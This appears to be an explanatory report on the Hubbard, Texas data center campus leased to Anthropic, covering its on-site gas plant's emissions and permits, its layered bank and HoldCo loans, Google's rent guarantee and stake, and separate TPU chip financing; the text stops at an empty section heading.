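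The turbines almost certainly need a major permit, because a 5.2 GW plant could hardly stay below the thresholds for a minor one. If the engines had a minor permit, Nexus has followed the same sequence as the developer in Abilene. Either way, construction at Hubbard is well underway and TCEQ has not yet ruled on most of the generating capacity, which makes a refusal more costly for everyone involved.

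### How much carbon dioxide would it emit?

Without the emission limits from Nexus's permits, the plant's emissions can be estimated only roughly, from its size. Burning gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. A generator that converts half of the heat into electricity therefore emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity, and one that converts 40% emits about 0.5 tonnes. Everllence says its engines are up to 50% efficient.

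These are estimates, not permitted amounts, and each row assumes that the stated output is constant all year:

| Case | Electricity per year | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| The approved engines, 490 MW | 4.3 TWh | 1.7 to 2.1 million tonnes |
| An average site load of 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 3.5 to 4.4 million tonnes |
| The whole 1.6 GW plant | 14 TWh | 5.6 to 7.0 million tonnes |
| The engines and all 5.2 GW of turbines | 50 TWh | 20 to 25 million tonnes |

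Figures for other Texas plants support the 1.6 GW estimate. Oil & Gas Watch's *Company plans massive gas power plant for data center* (2026) describes a proposed 2,409 MW plant that, with its data center, could emit more than 9.7 million US tons of greenhouse gases a year. Scaled to 1.6 GW, that is about 5.8 million tonnes. Floodlight reported a limit of 1.6 million tons for 360 MW at the Abilene plant, which scales to about 6.5 million tonnes.

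Emissions at Hubbard should be lower than the full-output figure because the spare machines won't run all the time. The 1 GW row is a more realistic guide to a finished first phase, and emissions would be lower still while the buildings were filling up. The table's estimates exclude methane that leaks from wells and pipelines before the gas reaches the site.

### Pollution, noise and gas demand

Residents raised concerns about environmental effects and noise at the county's February hearing, according to The Lakelander's *Commissioners approve Hubbard data center reinvestment zone* (2026). Nexus replied that the plant's emissions would be closely regulated at the federal level. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) applies much of federal air law in Texas through its own permits, so that regulation depends partly on the state. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the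 advocacy group Public Citizen, told Floodlight that the agency had a backlog of more than 1,400 enforcement cases and had resolved 39 in the past year. TCEQ said its few enforcement actions reflected high compliance.

The main local pollutants from gas plants include nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. The Houston Advanced Research Center's modeling found that Texas's nitrogen oxide emissions could rise by nearly 400% by 2031 if data centers rely on on-site gas, compared with 35% if they use grid connections and on-site wind and solar (Martinez, 2026, *Texas data centers could undo years of progress on air pollution*). These scenarios cover the whole state, and emissions from any one plant depend heavily on its pollution controls. The engines in Everllence's order will have catalysts that convert nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, and others that reduce carbon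 monoxide.

Nexus said it had measured existing sound levels and would keep the campus at or below 65 decibels, about the level of a normal conversation. The effect on neighbors depends on where Nexus measures the sound. A steady 65 decibels at the edge of a large site would fade before it reached most houses, but the same level outside a bedroom at night would be loud for the countryside. Hester notes that TCEQ has no authority over noise, so the agency can't use the air permit to enforce the promise.

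At full output and 40% to 50% efficiency, the plant would burn about 250 to 320 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 1% of Texas's gas production. One such plant is unlikely to raise gas prices much, but dozens might. Higher gas prices would then raise electricity bills, because gas plants supply a large share of the state's power.

Anthropic has made a public pledge about electricity costs. *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026), an article about a different venture, summarizes the pledge as Anthropic "covers the local electricity bill". This presumably means the price increases its data centers cause, not entire bills. The pledge may cost Anthropic little at Hubbard, since a campus without a grid connection doesn't compete for grid power or require new transmission lines. Any effect on local bills would come mainly through the price of gas and would be much harder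 to trace to a single campus.

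## Who is lending the money, and who is repaid first?

One set of loans pays for both the data center and the gas plant at Hubbard, so lenders have to judge two different kinds of project at once. *AI基建债成了烫手山芋*, 董's summary of the Financial Times' August report, compares this with Project Walleye, a Meta data center with its own power supply. That project had to offer investors a higher return because of the added risk.

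The banks led by Morgan Stanley have first claim on the campus's income. Eagle Point's group is paid next, and the owners keep whatever is left.

| Layer | Amount | Who provides it | Likely security | Place in line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan | $14 billion | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | Land, buildings, power plant, leases and power contracts | First | Unnamed sources (Reuters, via Tolomia) |
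| Revolving credit facility | About $1 billion | The same banks | Probably the same | Probably first, alongside the bridge loan | Subtraction from the $15 billion total |
| HoldCo loan | About $1.3 billion | Eagle Point and other investors | Shares in the project company | After the banks | Type of loan: company statement (Eagle Point, via w.media). Amount: unnamed sources (Bloomberg, via Dina) |
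| Owners' equity | Undisclosed | Nexus and its backers | None | Last | No published figure |

The actual terms aren't public, so the security column shows what lenders in each position normally get. The size of the revolving facility is also an inference. Octus heard of a single bridge loan of roughly $15 billion, which probably combines the two bank loans.

The loans add up to the reported $16 billion, so that figure excludes any cash from the owners. No company has publicly confirmed any of the amounts.

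### The banks' $15 billion

Nexus's bills for concrete, engines and switchgear will arrive over about two years, so it doesn't need the full $14 billion on the first day. Construction lenders usually release money in stages, as engineers confirm that the work is done. The borrower pays interest on what it has drawn and a much smaller fee on the rest.

The revolving facility is more flexible. Large campuses use cash unevenly, and a credit line can cover both timing gaps and unexpected costs, according to the technology news site btw.media. At about $1 billion, this one would equal 7% of the bridge loan. That would be a small reserve for a first-time developer if it were the only one, but the budget for the bridge loan probably includes another.

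The structure is ordinary. Octus reports that Crusoe, the developer that Google replaced at Goodnight, signed a package of about $5.5 billion with the same two parts and the same lead bank. In that deal too, the banks expected bond investors to take over the bridge loan.

Morgan Stanley is the only bank named in press accounts. 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, says several banks are leading the financing but doesn't identify the others. Nobody has published how much each bank agreed to lend. Banks often sell part of a large loan to other lenders soon after signing it, so the group of lenders may have changed since the summer.

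### Has the bank loan closed?

The banks had almost certainly signed by mid-August 2026, although neither they nor Nexus seem to have announced it. On 31 July, 第一财经's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026) reported that an announcement could come that day. Around then, btw.media warned that nobody had disclosed a signed agreement.

The best evidence of a signing is Eagle Point's statement on 19 August that its loan completed the first phase's capital structure, meaning the full set of loans and equity that pays for it. Eagle Point's group is unlikely to have provided $1.3 billion without a firm commitment from the banks, because that sum could build only a small part of the campus.

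No public figure shows how much of the signed loans Nexus has drawn. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in early August the banks planned to refinance the debt as soon as Nexus had drawn the loans, which suggests that some or all of the money was still undrawn.

It isn't public whether the banks release the money as construction proceeds or all at once. If they release it in stages, much of the $14 billion is probably still undrawn, since the first building isn't due until October 2027. Nexus could instead have drawn the whole bridge loan at once and kept the unspent part in a controlled account, which would cost more in interest but fit the banks' plan to refinance quickly. In either case, the banks are probably still the lenders, because the bond sale meant to replace their loan was delayed in October.

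### How a HoldCo loan works

The HoldCo loan involves at least the company that owns the campus and that company's parent. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists the owner of the first building as Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC, while Eagle Point's earlier loans went to Nexus Apex Holdings. Judging by the names, Apex Holdings appears to be the parent, but no public document shows the ownership chain. Eagle Point described the August borrower only as a subsidiary of Nexus.

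Once the campus is running, the money in such an arrangement normally moves in this order:

1. Anthropic pays its rent and power charges to the project company.
2. The project company pays its running costs.
3. It pays interest and principal to the banks, or to the bondholders who replace them, and tops up any reserves that the loan contract requires.
4. If it meets the conditions in that contract, it passes what is left to its parent.
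5. The parent pays Eagle Point's group.
6. The owners keep the remainder.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much the order of repayment matters. Suppose the senior debt is $15 billion at 7%, repaid in equal installments over 15 years. The project company would owe about $1.65 billion a year. If it had $1.9 billion left after running costs, it would pass the remaining $250 million to its parent. At 12% interest, the parent would owe Eagle Point's group $156 million, leaving $94 million for the owners.

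If income after running costs were 10% lower, at $1.71 billion, the senior lenders would still get everything they were owed. The parent would be left with only $60 million, $96 million less than the interest on the HoldCo loan, and the owners would get nothing.

Even that $60 million might not reach the parent. Senior lenders usually let a project company pay its parent only when its income exceeds its debt payments by a set margin, and they can hold back the cash until then. A HoldCo lender can therefore go unpaid even while the project company has cash.

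The HoldCo lender's main protection is usually a pledge of the parent's shares in the project company. If the parent defaults, the lender can take the shares and become the owner of the campus. But the project company would still owe the banks up to $15 billion, so the shares are valuable only if the campus is worth more than the company's debts.

Bloomberg's source called the August loan mezzanine debt, and Eagle Point called it a HoldCo loan. The labels overlap, but some mezzanine lenders lend directly to the project company and get a second claim on its buildings, while a HoldCo lender usually has no direct claim on the buildings. Eagle Point knows its own contract, so its term is the better guide, and that term implies a weaker position for the lender.

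No rent will reach the parent until late 2027 at the earliest, so Nexus must either have set money aside to cover interest until then or have agreed to add the unpaid interest to the loan. At 12%, eighteen months of unpaid interest would add about $240 million to the $1.3 billion.

### Eagle Point's path from $150 million to $1.3 billion

金融界, citing Bloomberg's source, reports that in September 2025 Eagle Point and Nexus planned a $150 million senior loan secured on the land, then enlarged the plan several times. The August loan is almost nine times the originally planned amount.

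The security seems to have changed over time. In March, Eagle Point announced the second of two loans of at least $100 million each. It called the loans "asset-backed", praised Nexus's "control of scarce gas engines" and credited its own equipment finance team. The engines may therefore have served as security alongside the land, which would make sense, since they are in short supply and a lender could resell them.

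By August, Eagle Point had moved from first in line for repayment to second. Its early loans had a senior claim on Nexus's assets, but the HoldCo loan ranks behind about $15 billion of bank debt. In return, Eagle Point was lending to a project that now had a tenant and Google's backing, rather than little more than land and a plan.

What happened to those early loans is unclear. Banks lending $15 billion would normally insist on the first claim on the land and the power plant, so Nexus probably had to repay Eagle Point's earlier loans or roll them into the new one. If it did, part of the $1.3 billion replaced old debt, and less than that amount was new money for construction.

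Nexus's chief executive thanked Eagle Point for four financings, but only the two senior loans and the HoldCo loan are publicly known. The fourth could have been a short loan between March and August, when construction was underway but the bank money had not yet arrived.

The only public interest rate is for an early loan, at SOFR plus 11 percentage points, or almost 15% a year at the end of 2025. The filing that Octus found predates the August loan, whose rate and maturity remain undisclosed.

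The new rate is probably lower, because the project now has a tenant. It is unlikely to be much below the 8.5% that investors wanted on the unguaranteed part of the TPU deal described by Epoch AI, since a HoldCo loan to a first-time developer looks at least as risky. At rates between 8.5% and 15%, interest would be roughly $110 million to $195 million a year.

The loan is a large but not overwhelming commitment for Eagle Point, which holds only part of it. The full $1.3 billion would equal about 9% of the $14 billion the firm manages, though individual funds could be more exposed than the firm as a whole. Eagle Point invests for members of the public as well as institutions. Coinlive, summarizing the Financial Times' March report, described the early lender as a publicly traded closed-end investment firm, one with a fixed number of shares that anyone can buy on a stock exchange. If a listed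 fund holds part of the August loan, its later filings should show the rate and the maturity.

Jennifer Powers, who heads infrastructure credit at Eagle Point, said in the August announcement that the financing let Nexus reach its final investment decision in less than a year. The statement is marketing by a lender that wants more business like this, but it is specific, and Nexus's chief executive supported it in the same release. Developers usually make this decision before they start building, but work at Hubbard had begun months earlier. Nexus and its early lenders were taking a considerable risk that the larger loans would not arrive.

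### How much have the owners put in?

Nobody has published how much the owners contributed, and the amount could be small. Banks usually require the owners to pay for part of a project, so that the owners lose money first if something goes wrong. But a parent company can borrow that money through a HoldCo loan and put it into the project company as equity. The banks may therefore count Eagle Point's $1.3 billion as the owners' money, although the parent has to repay it with interest.

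If the HoldCo loan were the only money besides the bank debt, the banks would be funding 92% of the project and the owners nothing. That is an extreme case, because Nexus has presumably spent some of its own money on land and planning. Transition Equity Partners bought a stake in Nexus in December 2025, but not necessarily in this campus. Google was to receive its reported stake of about 20% in return for its guarantee, so it may not have put in any cash.

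Data center developers commonly borrow heavily. Octus reported in June that another developer, Yondr, was preparing a bond of about $715 million that would cover a high share of its project's cost. Yondr would not have to repay any principal until the bond came due.

### The missing terms

The most important undisclosed number is probably the length of Anthropic's leases, because it determines how long the lenders have to get their money back. At 7%, repaying $15 billion would take about $2.1 billion a year over ten years, $1.65 billion over 15 years or $1.4 billion over 20. If the leases were short, either Anthropic would have to pay a high rent or the lenders would have to rely on another tenant.

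Anthropic's other contracts give a rough idea of how long the Hubbard leases could run. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the company's power deals last 20 years. The $321.4 billion is the total value of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not yet started. The four Hubbard leases may be among them, but the total doesn't show the length of any one lease.

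The interest rate on the bank loans and the date by which Nexus must repay the bridge loan are also secret. The covenants are too, according to btw.media. Covenants are promises in a loan contract, such as a limit on further borrowing or a deadline for finishing a building, and breaking one can let the lenders demand early repayment. The banks' covenants will determine when cash can leave the project company, so they matter even more to Eagle Point than to the banks.

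### Why do the chips have separate financing?

The $15 billion from the banks doesn't pay for any of the TPUs that Anthropic plans to run at Hubbard, according to 董. Tolomia reports that Anthropic has a separate vendor-financing arrangement for the TPUs with Broadcom, in which the supplier helps its customer pay for the product.

Chips and buildings suit different lenders because a building can earn rent for decades, while an AI chip may be out of date within a few years. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's longest power deals last four times as long as its chip leases, which puts the chip leases at about five years. Chips can also be moved to another site if one campus is late, so tying them to a single building's debt would be awkward.

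The chips will probably cost more than the campus. In June, Broadcom (2026) announced $35 billion of financing, led by the investment firm Apollo with Blackstone, for more than 1 GW of computing capacity for Anthropic. The 1.6 GW plant in Hubbard might support roughly 850 MW of computers. At a similar price per gigawatt, they would cost up to $30 billion, nearly twice the loans for the buildings and the plant.

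In the June deal, a special-purpose company borrows money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, and the rent repays the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists three blocks of debt of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, the debt is on that company's books, not Anthropic's. Broadcom's June quarterly report put its guarantee of the debt at no more than $29 billion, so investors still bear some of the risk. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, call the backing a risky way for Broadcom to sell more chips.

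Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that Anthropic published in October with its application to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange. When an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly rent for chips, Anthropic can issue a note, a written promise to pay later, instead of paying cash, for up to $42 billion of rent.

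The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion if left unpaid for five years.

A third deal followed in late October. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom's partners in the transaction are Morgan Stanley, Citi, Blackstone and Bank of America, and that deliveries would start in 2027. Morgan Stanley is therefore involved in financing both Anthropic's chips and the Hubbard campus.

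It isn't clear which of these deals will supply Hubbard. Augment lists Texas among the states due to receive chips from the June deal, but Texas has many data centers. The $42 billion contract best fits the description of vendor financing. It took effect in March, before the first reports of that arrangement in July. The October deal fits the schedule better, since Hubbard will need its chips from late 2027. Hubbard could also draw on more than one deal.

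Whichever deal it is, the lenders to the campus will probably have no claim on the TPUs, because those belong to someone else, who would usually have the right to come in and remove them. The lenders can normally seize the land, the buildings and the power plant, and collect what Anthropic owes under its leases and power contracts.

Broadcom's notes both help and hurt the campus's lenders. Postponing its chip rent leaves Anthropic more cash to pay its landlords. But the postponed rent becomes a growing debt, and if Anthropic failed, Broadcom would compete with Nexus for whatever money was left.

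## What does Google guarantee, and what does it get?

The lenders' most valuable security at Hubbard is the money Anthropic will owe under its leases and power contracts. Google has reportedly agreed to pay if Anthropic doesn't, but neither company has published the guarantee. Unnamed people described its terms to the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and CNBC in late July 2026, and to the Financial Times a few days later.

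### The reported terms

Google guarantees Anthropic's payments for rent under its four data center leases and for electricity from the on-site plant, according to Quartz (2026), which drew on the Reuters and CNBC reports. The same loans pay for the buildings and the plant, so the lenders had good reason to want both guaranteed, since the rent alone might not cover the debt. BTW Media adds that a power plant takes years to earn back its cost, while demand for AI computing can change much faster.

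Reports put the guarantee at "billions of dollars" without giving an exact figure. According to 第一财经, one of the people who described the deal said Google had promised only the minimum the banks needed to complete the financing. Quartz repeats the claim without mentioning that it came from a single source. The claim is plausible, though, since Google has little reason to promise more than the banks require.

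The limit might be a maximum sum, a term shorter than the leases, or coverage of the basic rent but not the running costs. BTW Media lists the cap, duration and triggers among the unpublished terms.

In return, Google expects a stake of about 20%. Techstrong IT describes this as a share of the combined data center and power facility, so Google would profit from the electricity as well as the rent. No company has confirmed the stake. It is also unclear whether Google would own shares outright or hold warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), and whether the stake extends to later phases of the campus.

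### When does the guarantee start?

On 5 August the Financial Times reported that Google's backing takes effect only when the data center is complete. Until then, according to 董's account of the story, investors bear the risk of delays and cost overruns, so the bonds that replace the bank loans will probably have a junk rating.

The most important known limit on the guarantee is that the banks, or the bondholders who replace them, will have money at risk for more than a year before it begins. That matters because a first-time developer is most likely to run into trouble during construction.

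The start date comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, but it fits what Google has done elsewhere. The Information reported in August that Google had guaranteed leases at about ten projects totaling 2.4 GW. The projects weren't finished, so none of the guarantees had taken effect, according to 张 in *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*.

Google has little rent to cover during construction, since Anthropic presumably won't owe any until it can use the buildings. The guarantee's start date matters more if Anthropic fails during that period. A guarantee already in force might oblige Google to take over the rent when the buildings open. If the guarantee begins only on completion, the lenders might be left with finished buildings and nobody obliged to pay for them. It is unclear from the reports which would happen at Hubbard.

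They also don't explain what counts as complete. Because Anthropic has four leases, Google's guarantee could start one building at a time, beginning in late 2027. Or it could start only when all four buildings and the power plant are ready, which might not be until 2029. That would be much worse for the lenders, because most of the plant still needs an air permit, and a delay there would hold up the guarantee for every building.

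Google has accepted stricter terms at least once. Hut 8 is building a data center for Fluidstack, which rents out AI computing. 张 cites the rating agency Fitch, which found that Google would owe all the payments on the 15-year lease if Fluidstack defaulted, and that neither side could escape its obligations even after a serious construction delay. If the Financial Times is right, Hubbard's lenders have weaker protection than Hut 8's.

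### Is it a guarantee of the rent or of the debt?

According to Dina's retelling, Bloomberg reported in August that Google was guaranteeing the senior debt. That would be a much larger promise, because Google would have to pay if Nexus fell short on its loan payments for any reason. The table shows what each guarantee would normally mean at Hubbard, though the actual contract could differ.

| What goes wrong | If Google guarantees rent and power payments | If Google guarantees the senior debt |
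|---|---|---|
| Anthropic misses a payment after opening | Google pays the missed amount, up to any cap | Google pays if Nexus then misses a loan payment |
| The campus opens late | Google pays nothing, because no rent is due | Google pays if Nexus can't meet its loan payments |
| The power plant fails and the contracts let Anthropic pay less | Google pays nothing for the reduction | Google pays if Nexus falls short |
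| Nexus can't replace the bridge loan when it comes due | Google pays nothing | Google could owe the whole balance |

The evidence suggests that Google guarantees the rent and power payments. The August description is less detailed than the July reports and hard to reconcile with the expected junk rating. If Google had promised to repay the senior debt in all circumstances, investors would treat that debt almost like Google's own, and a rating below investment grade would make no sense.

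Bloomberg also seems to use the phrase "debt payments" loosely. According to Dina, it reported that Google had backstopped such payments at a number of other data centers. But in one of those deals, Google guaranteed the tenant's rent to help the developer, TeraWulf, borrow. Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf, describes a guarantee of $1.8 billion of the tenant's "lease obligations for project-related debt financing".

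That wording suggests how people who knew the deal could have given both descriptions of Hubbard. If the banks asked for just enough guaranteed rent to repay their loans, someone could reasonably say that Google stood behind the senior debt. But Google would still owe the lenders nothing if the campus were late or a refinancing failed. Google could have agreed to a broader guarantee between July and August, but no report describes such a change.

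### What is Google's credit worth to Nexus?

For example, each percentage point off the interest rate on $15 billion of debt would save $150 million a year at first, and less as the borrower repays the loan. If Nexus repaid it in equal installments over 15 years, a rate of 7% instead of 8% would save about $1.6 billion in total.

Nobody has published how much Google's backing lowers the interest rate at Hubbard, but two other rates give a rough idea. In its quarterly report for the period to 30 June, Alphabet (2026) lists $20 billion of dollar bonds that it sold early in the year, with an average rate of 4.8% and an average maturity of 15 years. Investors in the separate financing of Anthropic's TPUs wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. The difference is 3.7 percentage points, or $555 million a year on $15 billion.

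Nexus probably won't save that much, because Google's promise doesn't cover construction and may not cover all the rent. But without Google's backing, Nexus might have had to pay more than 8.5%, if banks had been willing to lend it $15 billion at all.

Even a smaller saving could decide whether the owners make any money. In the earlier hypothetical example, the campus had $1.9 billion a year left after running costs, and the owners kept $94 million of it when the senior debt cost 7%. At 9%, the senior lenders would take $1.86 billion. The remaining $39 million wouldn't cover the interest on the HoldCo loan, so the owners would get nothing. Giving Google a fifth of the project to avoid that looks worthwhile for Nexus.

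The benefit also depends on the terms of Google's promise, as two of its earlier deals show. In September 2025, TeraWulf was preparing to borrow for a site with a Google backstop, and Blockhead (2025) reported that rating agencies were considering where in the junk range to rate the debt. Google's backing was likely to earn the debt a higher rating within that range, but not an investment-grade one.

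That December, the developers of another Google-backed site, in Abernathy, Texas, offered junk-bond investors $1.28 billion of five-year notes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). Morgan Stanley arranged both deals and is now the lead bank at Hubbard.

Other Google-backed projects have received better ratings. Fitch leaned heavily on Google's guarantees when it rated such projects investment grade, Anubhav Arora, a credit analyst at the agency, said, according to 张. Google's backing alone therefore doesn't determine the rating. The details still secret at Hubbard, such as the cap and the start date, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in interest.

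### Earlier deals with TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8

Google began using this model in 2025 at sites that bitcoin miners were converting for AI. The miners had land and power connections but weak credit. Their tenant, Fluidstack, was a startup, so its lease gave lenders little reassurance either.

In the first deal, in August 2025, TeraWulf leased part of its western New York site to Fluidstack for ten years, for about $3.7 billion. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants for about 41 million TeraWulf shares, around 8% of the company. Fluidstack took more space the same month, which raised the value of the contracts to $6.7 billion. Google increased its guarantee to $3.2 billion and its warrants to about 14% of the company, according to Paul, Weiss.

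In both versions, Google's guarantee covered a little less than half of the contracted revenue. This is a useful precedent for Hubbard because it shows that lenders can accept a guarantee well short of the full rent. They need Google to protect enough income to repay the loans, but not the developer's profit.

In September, Google agreed to cover $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's lease at a Texas site owned by Cipher Mining. Fortune (2025) reported that Google would receive 5.4% of Cipher's equity in return. 张 describes this holding, too, as warrants, so a Google "stake" in press reports can mean a right to buy shares rather than shares Google already owns.

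TeraWulf and Fluidstack then formed a joint venture for the Abernathy site. According to Paul, Weiss, Google's guarantee there is $1.3 billion, and the 25-year commitment is worth $9.5 billion. The guarantee equals about 14% of the contracted revenue, a far smaller share than in New York. The longer contract may explain part of the difference, since lenders who expect to be repaid in the early years don't need Google to guarantee the later ones.

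| Site | Tenant | What Google guarantees | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, western New York | Fluidstack | $3.2 billion of lease obligations | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf |
| Cipher, Texas | Fluidstack | $1.4 billion of lease obligations | Warrants for 5.4% of Cipher |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | $1.3 billion of lease obligations | No separate equity reported |
| Hut 8 | Fluidstack | Payments on a 15-year lease worth $7 billion | No warrants |
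| Hubbard | Anthropic | Rent on four leases and power payments; amount undisclosed | About 20% of the project, expected |

Google took on more risk in the Hut 8 deal than in the others and got no warrants. People familiar with the deal told The Information that Google was unlikely to repeat it. Compared with that deal, Hubbard is a return to the usual terms, in which Google limits its guarantee and receives equity.

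The value of the Hubbard stake depends on one campus, while the earlier warrants in TeraWulf and Cipher gain value if the whole company does well. The stake would also be much harder to sell than the shares from those warrants, which Google could sell on a stock exchange.

The public record doesn't confirm the claim that Google backs Anthropic's rent at five locations. The table lists five sites, but Anthropic is the direct tenant only at Hubbard. Fluidstack holds the lease at the others, and in many of its deals it fills the building with TPUs and rents the computing power to Anthropic. One could count those sites as Anthropic's, and Alphabet's own executives reportedly focus on the risk that the final customer, rather than Fluidstack, will fail. But The Information's total of about ten projects doesn't show how many serve Anthropic.

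### How the guarantees appear in Alphabet's accounts

A guarantee requires no cash at signing, so Alphabet records only an estimate of what it is likely to cost and discloses the maximum it could owe in the notes to its accounts. If Google had lent Nexus $15 billion instead, Alphabet would have paid out the cash and recorded the loan as an asset. If Google had built the campus itself, the cost would have counted as capital spending, and depreciation on the buildings would have reduced Alphabet's profit each year.

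On 30 June 2026 that maximum was $43.8 billion for all of Alphabet's data center backstops, and the liability on its balance sheet was $815 million, or 1.9% of the maximum. At the end of 2025 the liability was $69 million, or 0.4% of the maximum. The liability is an estimate based on Alphabet's assumptions about how likely the tenants are to default and how much it could recover. Its estimated cost per dollar guaranteed more than quadrupled in those six months. Alphabet doesn't explain why in its filing, but riskier tenants or longer contracts would have that effect.

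Alphabet classifies these guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. It revalues them every quarter, and the changes in value affect its profit. In the first half of 2026, these changes produced a loss of only $77 million, although the liability rose by almost $750 million. Alphabet probably recorded most of the increase when it signed new guarantees, alongside the warrants or other benefits it received in return.

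The notes also describe the contracts' standard features. The contracts run for up to 15 more years, and the amount at risk falls as tenants pay. After a default, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space. It can also end a guarantee early, under certain conditions or after a set period, by making a termination payment. Cash or equity from the other party may offset part of that payment. Nobody has reported whether the Hubbard contract has all of these features.

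*Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) traces how quickly the total Google guarantees has grown since September 2025. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) adds the figures from the next quarterly filing.

| Date | Signed data center backstops | Promised but not yet signed | Guarantees for power equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $6.5 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
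| 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $24.1 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $48.0 billion | $27.7 billion | $22.8 billion |

The September amounts add up to $98.5 billion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over nine months* (Rijo, 2026) reports the same total. The power column is probably unrelated to Hubbard, because those guarantees help suppliers order equipment for electricity that Alphabet plans to buy itself, while Anthropic buys the electricity at Hubbard.

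Alphabet doesn't name the developers or tenants it covers, so its filings don't show how much it guaranteed at Hubbard. The June total in those filings averages about $18 billion per gigawatt across the 2.4 GW that The Information reported. At that rate, the Hubbard guarantee would be about $15 billion if the site's computers use roughly 850 MW.

A new promise of that size doesn't fit the third-quarter figures. Signed backstops rose by only $4.2 billion between June and September, and promised ones by $3.6 billion. Since most of the sites were unfinished, tenants' payments can't have reduced the older guarantees by much. Either Google had committed to Hubbard by the end of June, a month before the Wall Street Journal's report, or its guarantee there is well below average. An early commitment would fit the Financial Times' report in March that Google was close to a deal, and a small guarantee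 would fit the source's claim that Google promised the minimum.

Alphabet also keeps the debts of these data center companies off its balance sheet, arguing that it doesn't direct the activities that matter most to their results. A 20% stake at Hubbard probably wouldn't change that, as long as Nexus runs the project. Alphabet's accounts would then show a small liability for the guarantee and an investment for the stake, but not the campus's $16 billion of loans.

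### What Google gains, and what it could lose

Google's main reward is probably chip sales. It wants AI companies to use its TPUs instead of Nvidia's processors, and customers need buildings to house them. According to 张, two people with direct knowledge told The Information that Google internally estimates its future TPU revenue will far exceed what it might owe on the guarantees. Google made those estimates while wanting to make the deals, and how much it will earn from the chips at Hubbard isn't public.

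With the guarantee, Google also avoids paying for construction while its cash is tight. Sean calculates that Alphabet's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $132.0 billion, almost $5 billion more than the cash its operations produced. Building the Hubbard campus itself would eventually have added about $16 billion to its capital spending, equal to 12% of the nine-month total.

Google's equity may bring in little for years, because owners are paid after all the lenders. In the invented example, $94 million a year is left for the owners, and Google's 20% share would be $19 million. Google would earn more once the debt was paid off. If the campus still produced $1.9 billion a year after running costs, Google's share would be $380 million a year, but that would require a tenant willing to pay a similar rent for a building about 15 years old. Google could also profit earlier by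 selling its stake, if the campus fills up and rises in value.

Google could owe billions of dollars if Anthropic stopped paying. At the average rate Alphabet applied to all its backstops in June, a $15 billion guarantee would add about $280 million to its recorded liabilities. That is an estimate of the average outcome, and a default early in the leases could cost many times more.

Jordan Chalfin, head of technology research at the credit research firm CreditSights, told The Information that the maximum figures needn't cause much concern, because in a default Google could usually take over the lease and either use the scarce computing space or rent it to someone else. This argument is fairly strong at Hubbard, where the buildings are meant for Google's own chips. Fitch's Arora also noted that Google had generated more than $185 billion in operating cash flow in the past 12 months, so it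 could afford a large payment.

Chalfin's reasoning works best if one tenant fails while demand for AI computing stays high. But many of the Fluidstack sites that Google backs also depend on Anthropic. A slump severe enough to stop Anthropic paying its rent could leave Google with several data centers at once, when few other companies wanted the space.

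## Why is Anthropic renting this campus?

Anthropic has more demand than its computers can meet, and long leases cost it less than renting machines at short notice. In its S-1, published in October 2026, the company explains why it wants sites like this one. An S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public.

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic writes there that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs before. That has been expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, almost 30% of its revenue.

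### Three ways to get computing power

An AI company can buy cloud service, which means using machines that another company owns and runs. It can also rent a building and fill it with chips that it has bought or leased, or it can build and own the whole site.

| | Cloud service | Rented building | Owned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays up front | The cloud company | The landlord for the building; the AI company or a chip-leasing company for the chips | The AI company |
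| Who controls the machines | The cloud company | The AI company, or an operator it hires | The AI company |
| Usual commitment | Months to many years | About 5 years for chips, 10 to 20 for the building | The life of the building |

Anthropic is renting the building at Hubbard and will probably lease the chips too. It calls this approach Anthropic Direct. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first such data center opened this year and that Fluidstack provides development and operating services for the program. It isn't clear who will operate the machines at Hubbard.

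Anthropic owns very little of its infrastructure. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, about 3% of its revenue.

### What Anthropic gains and takes on

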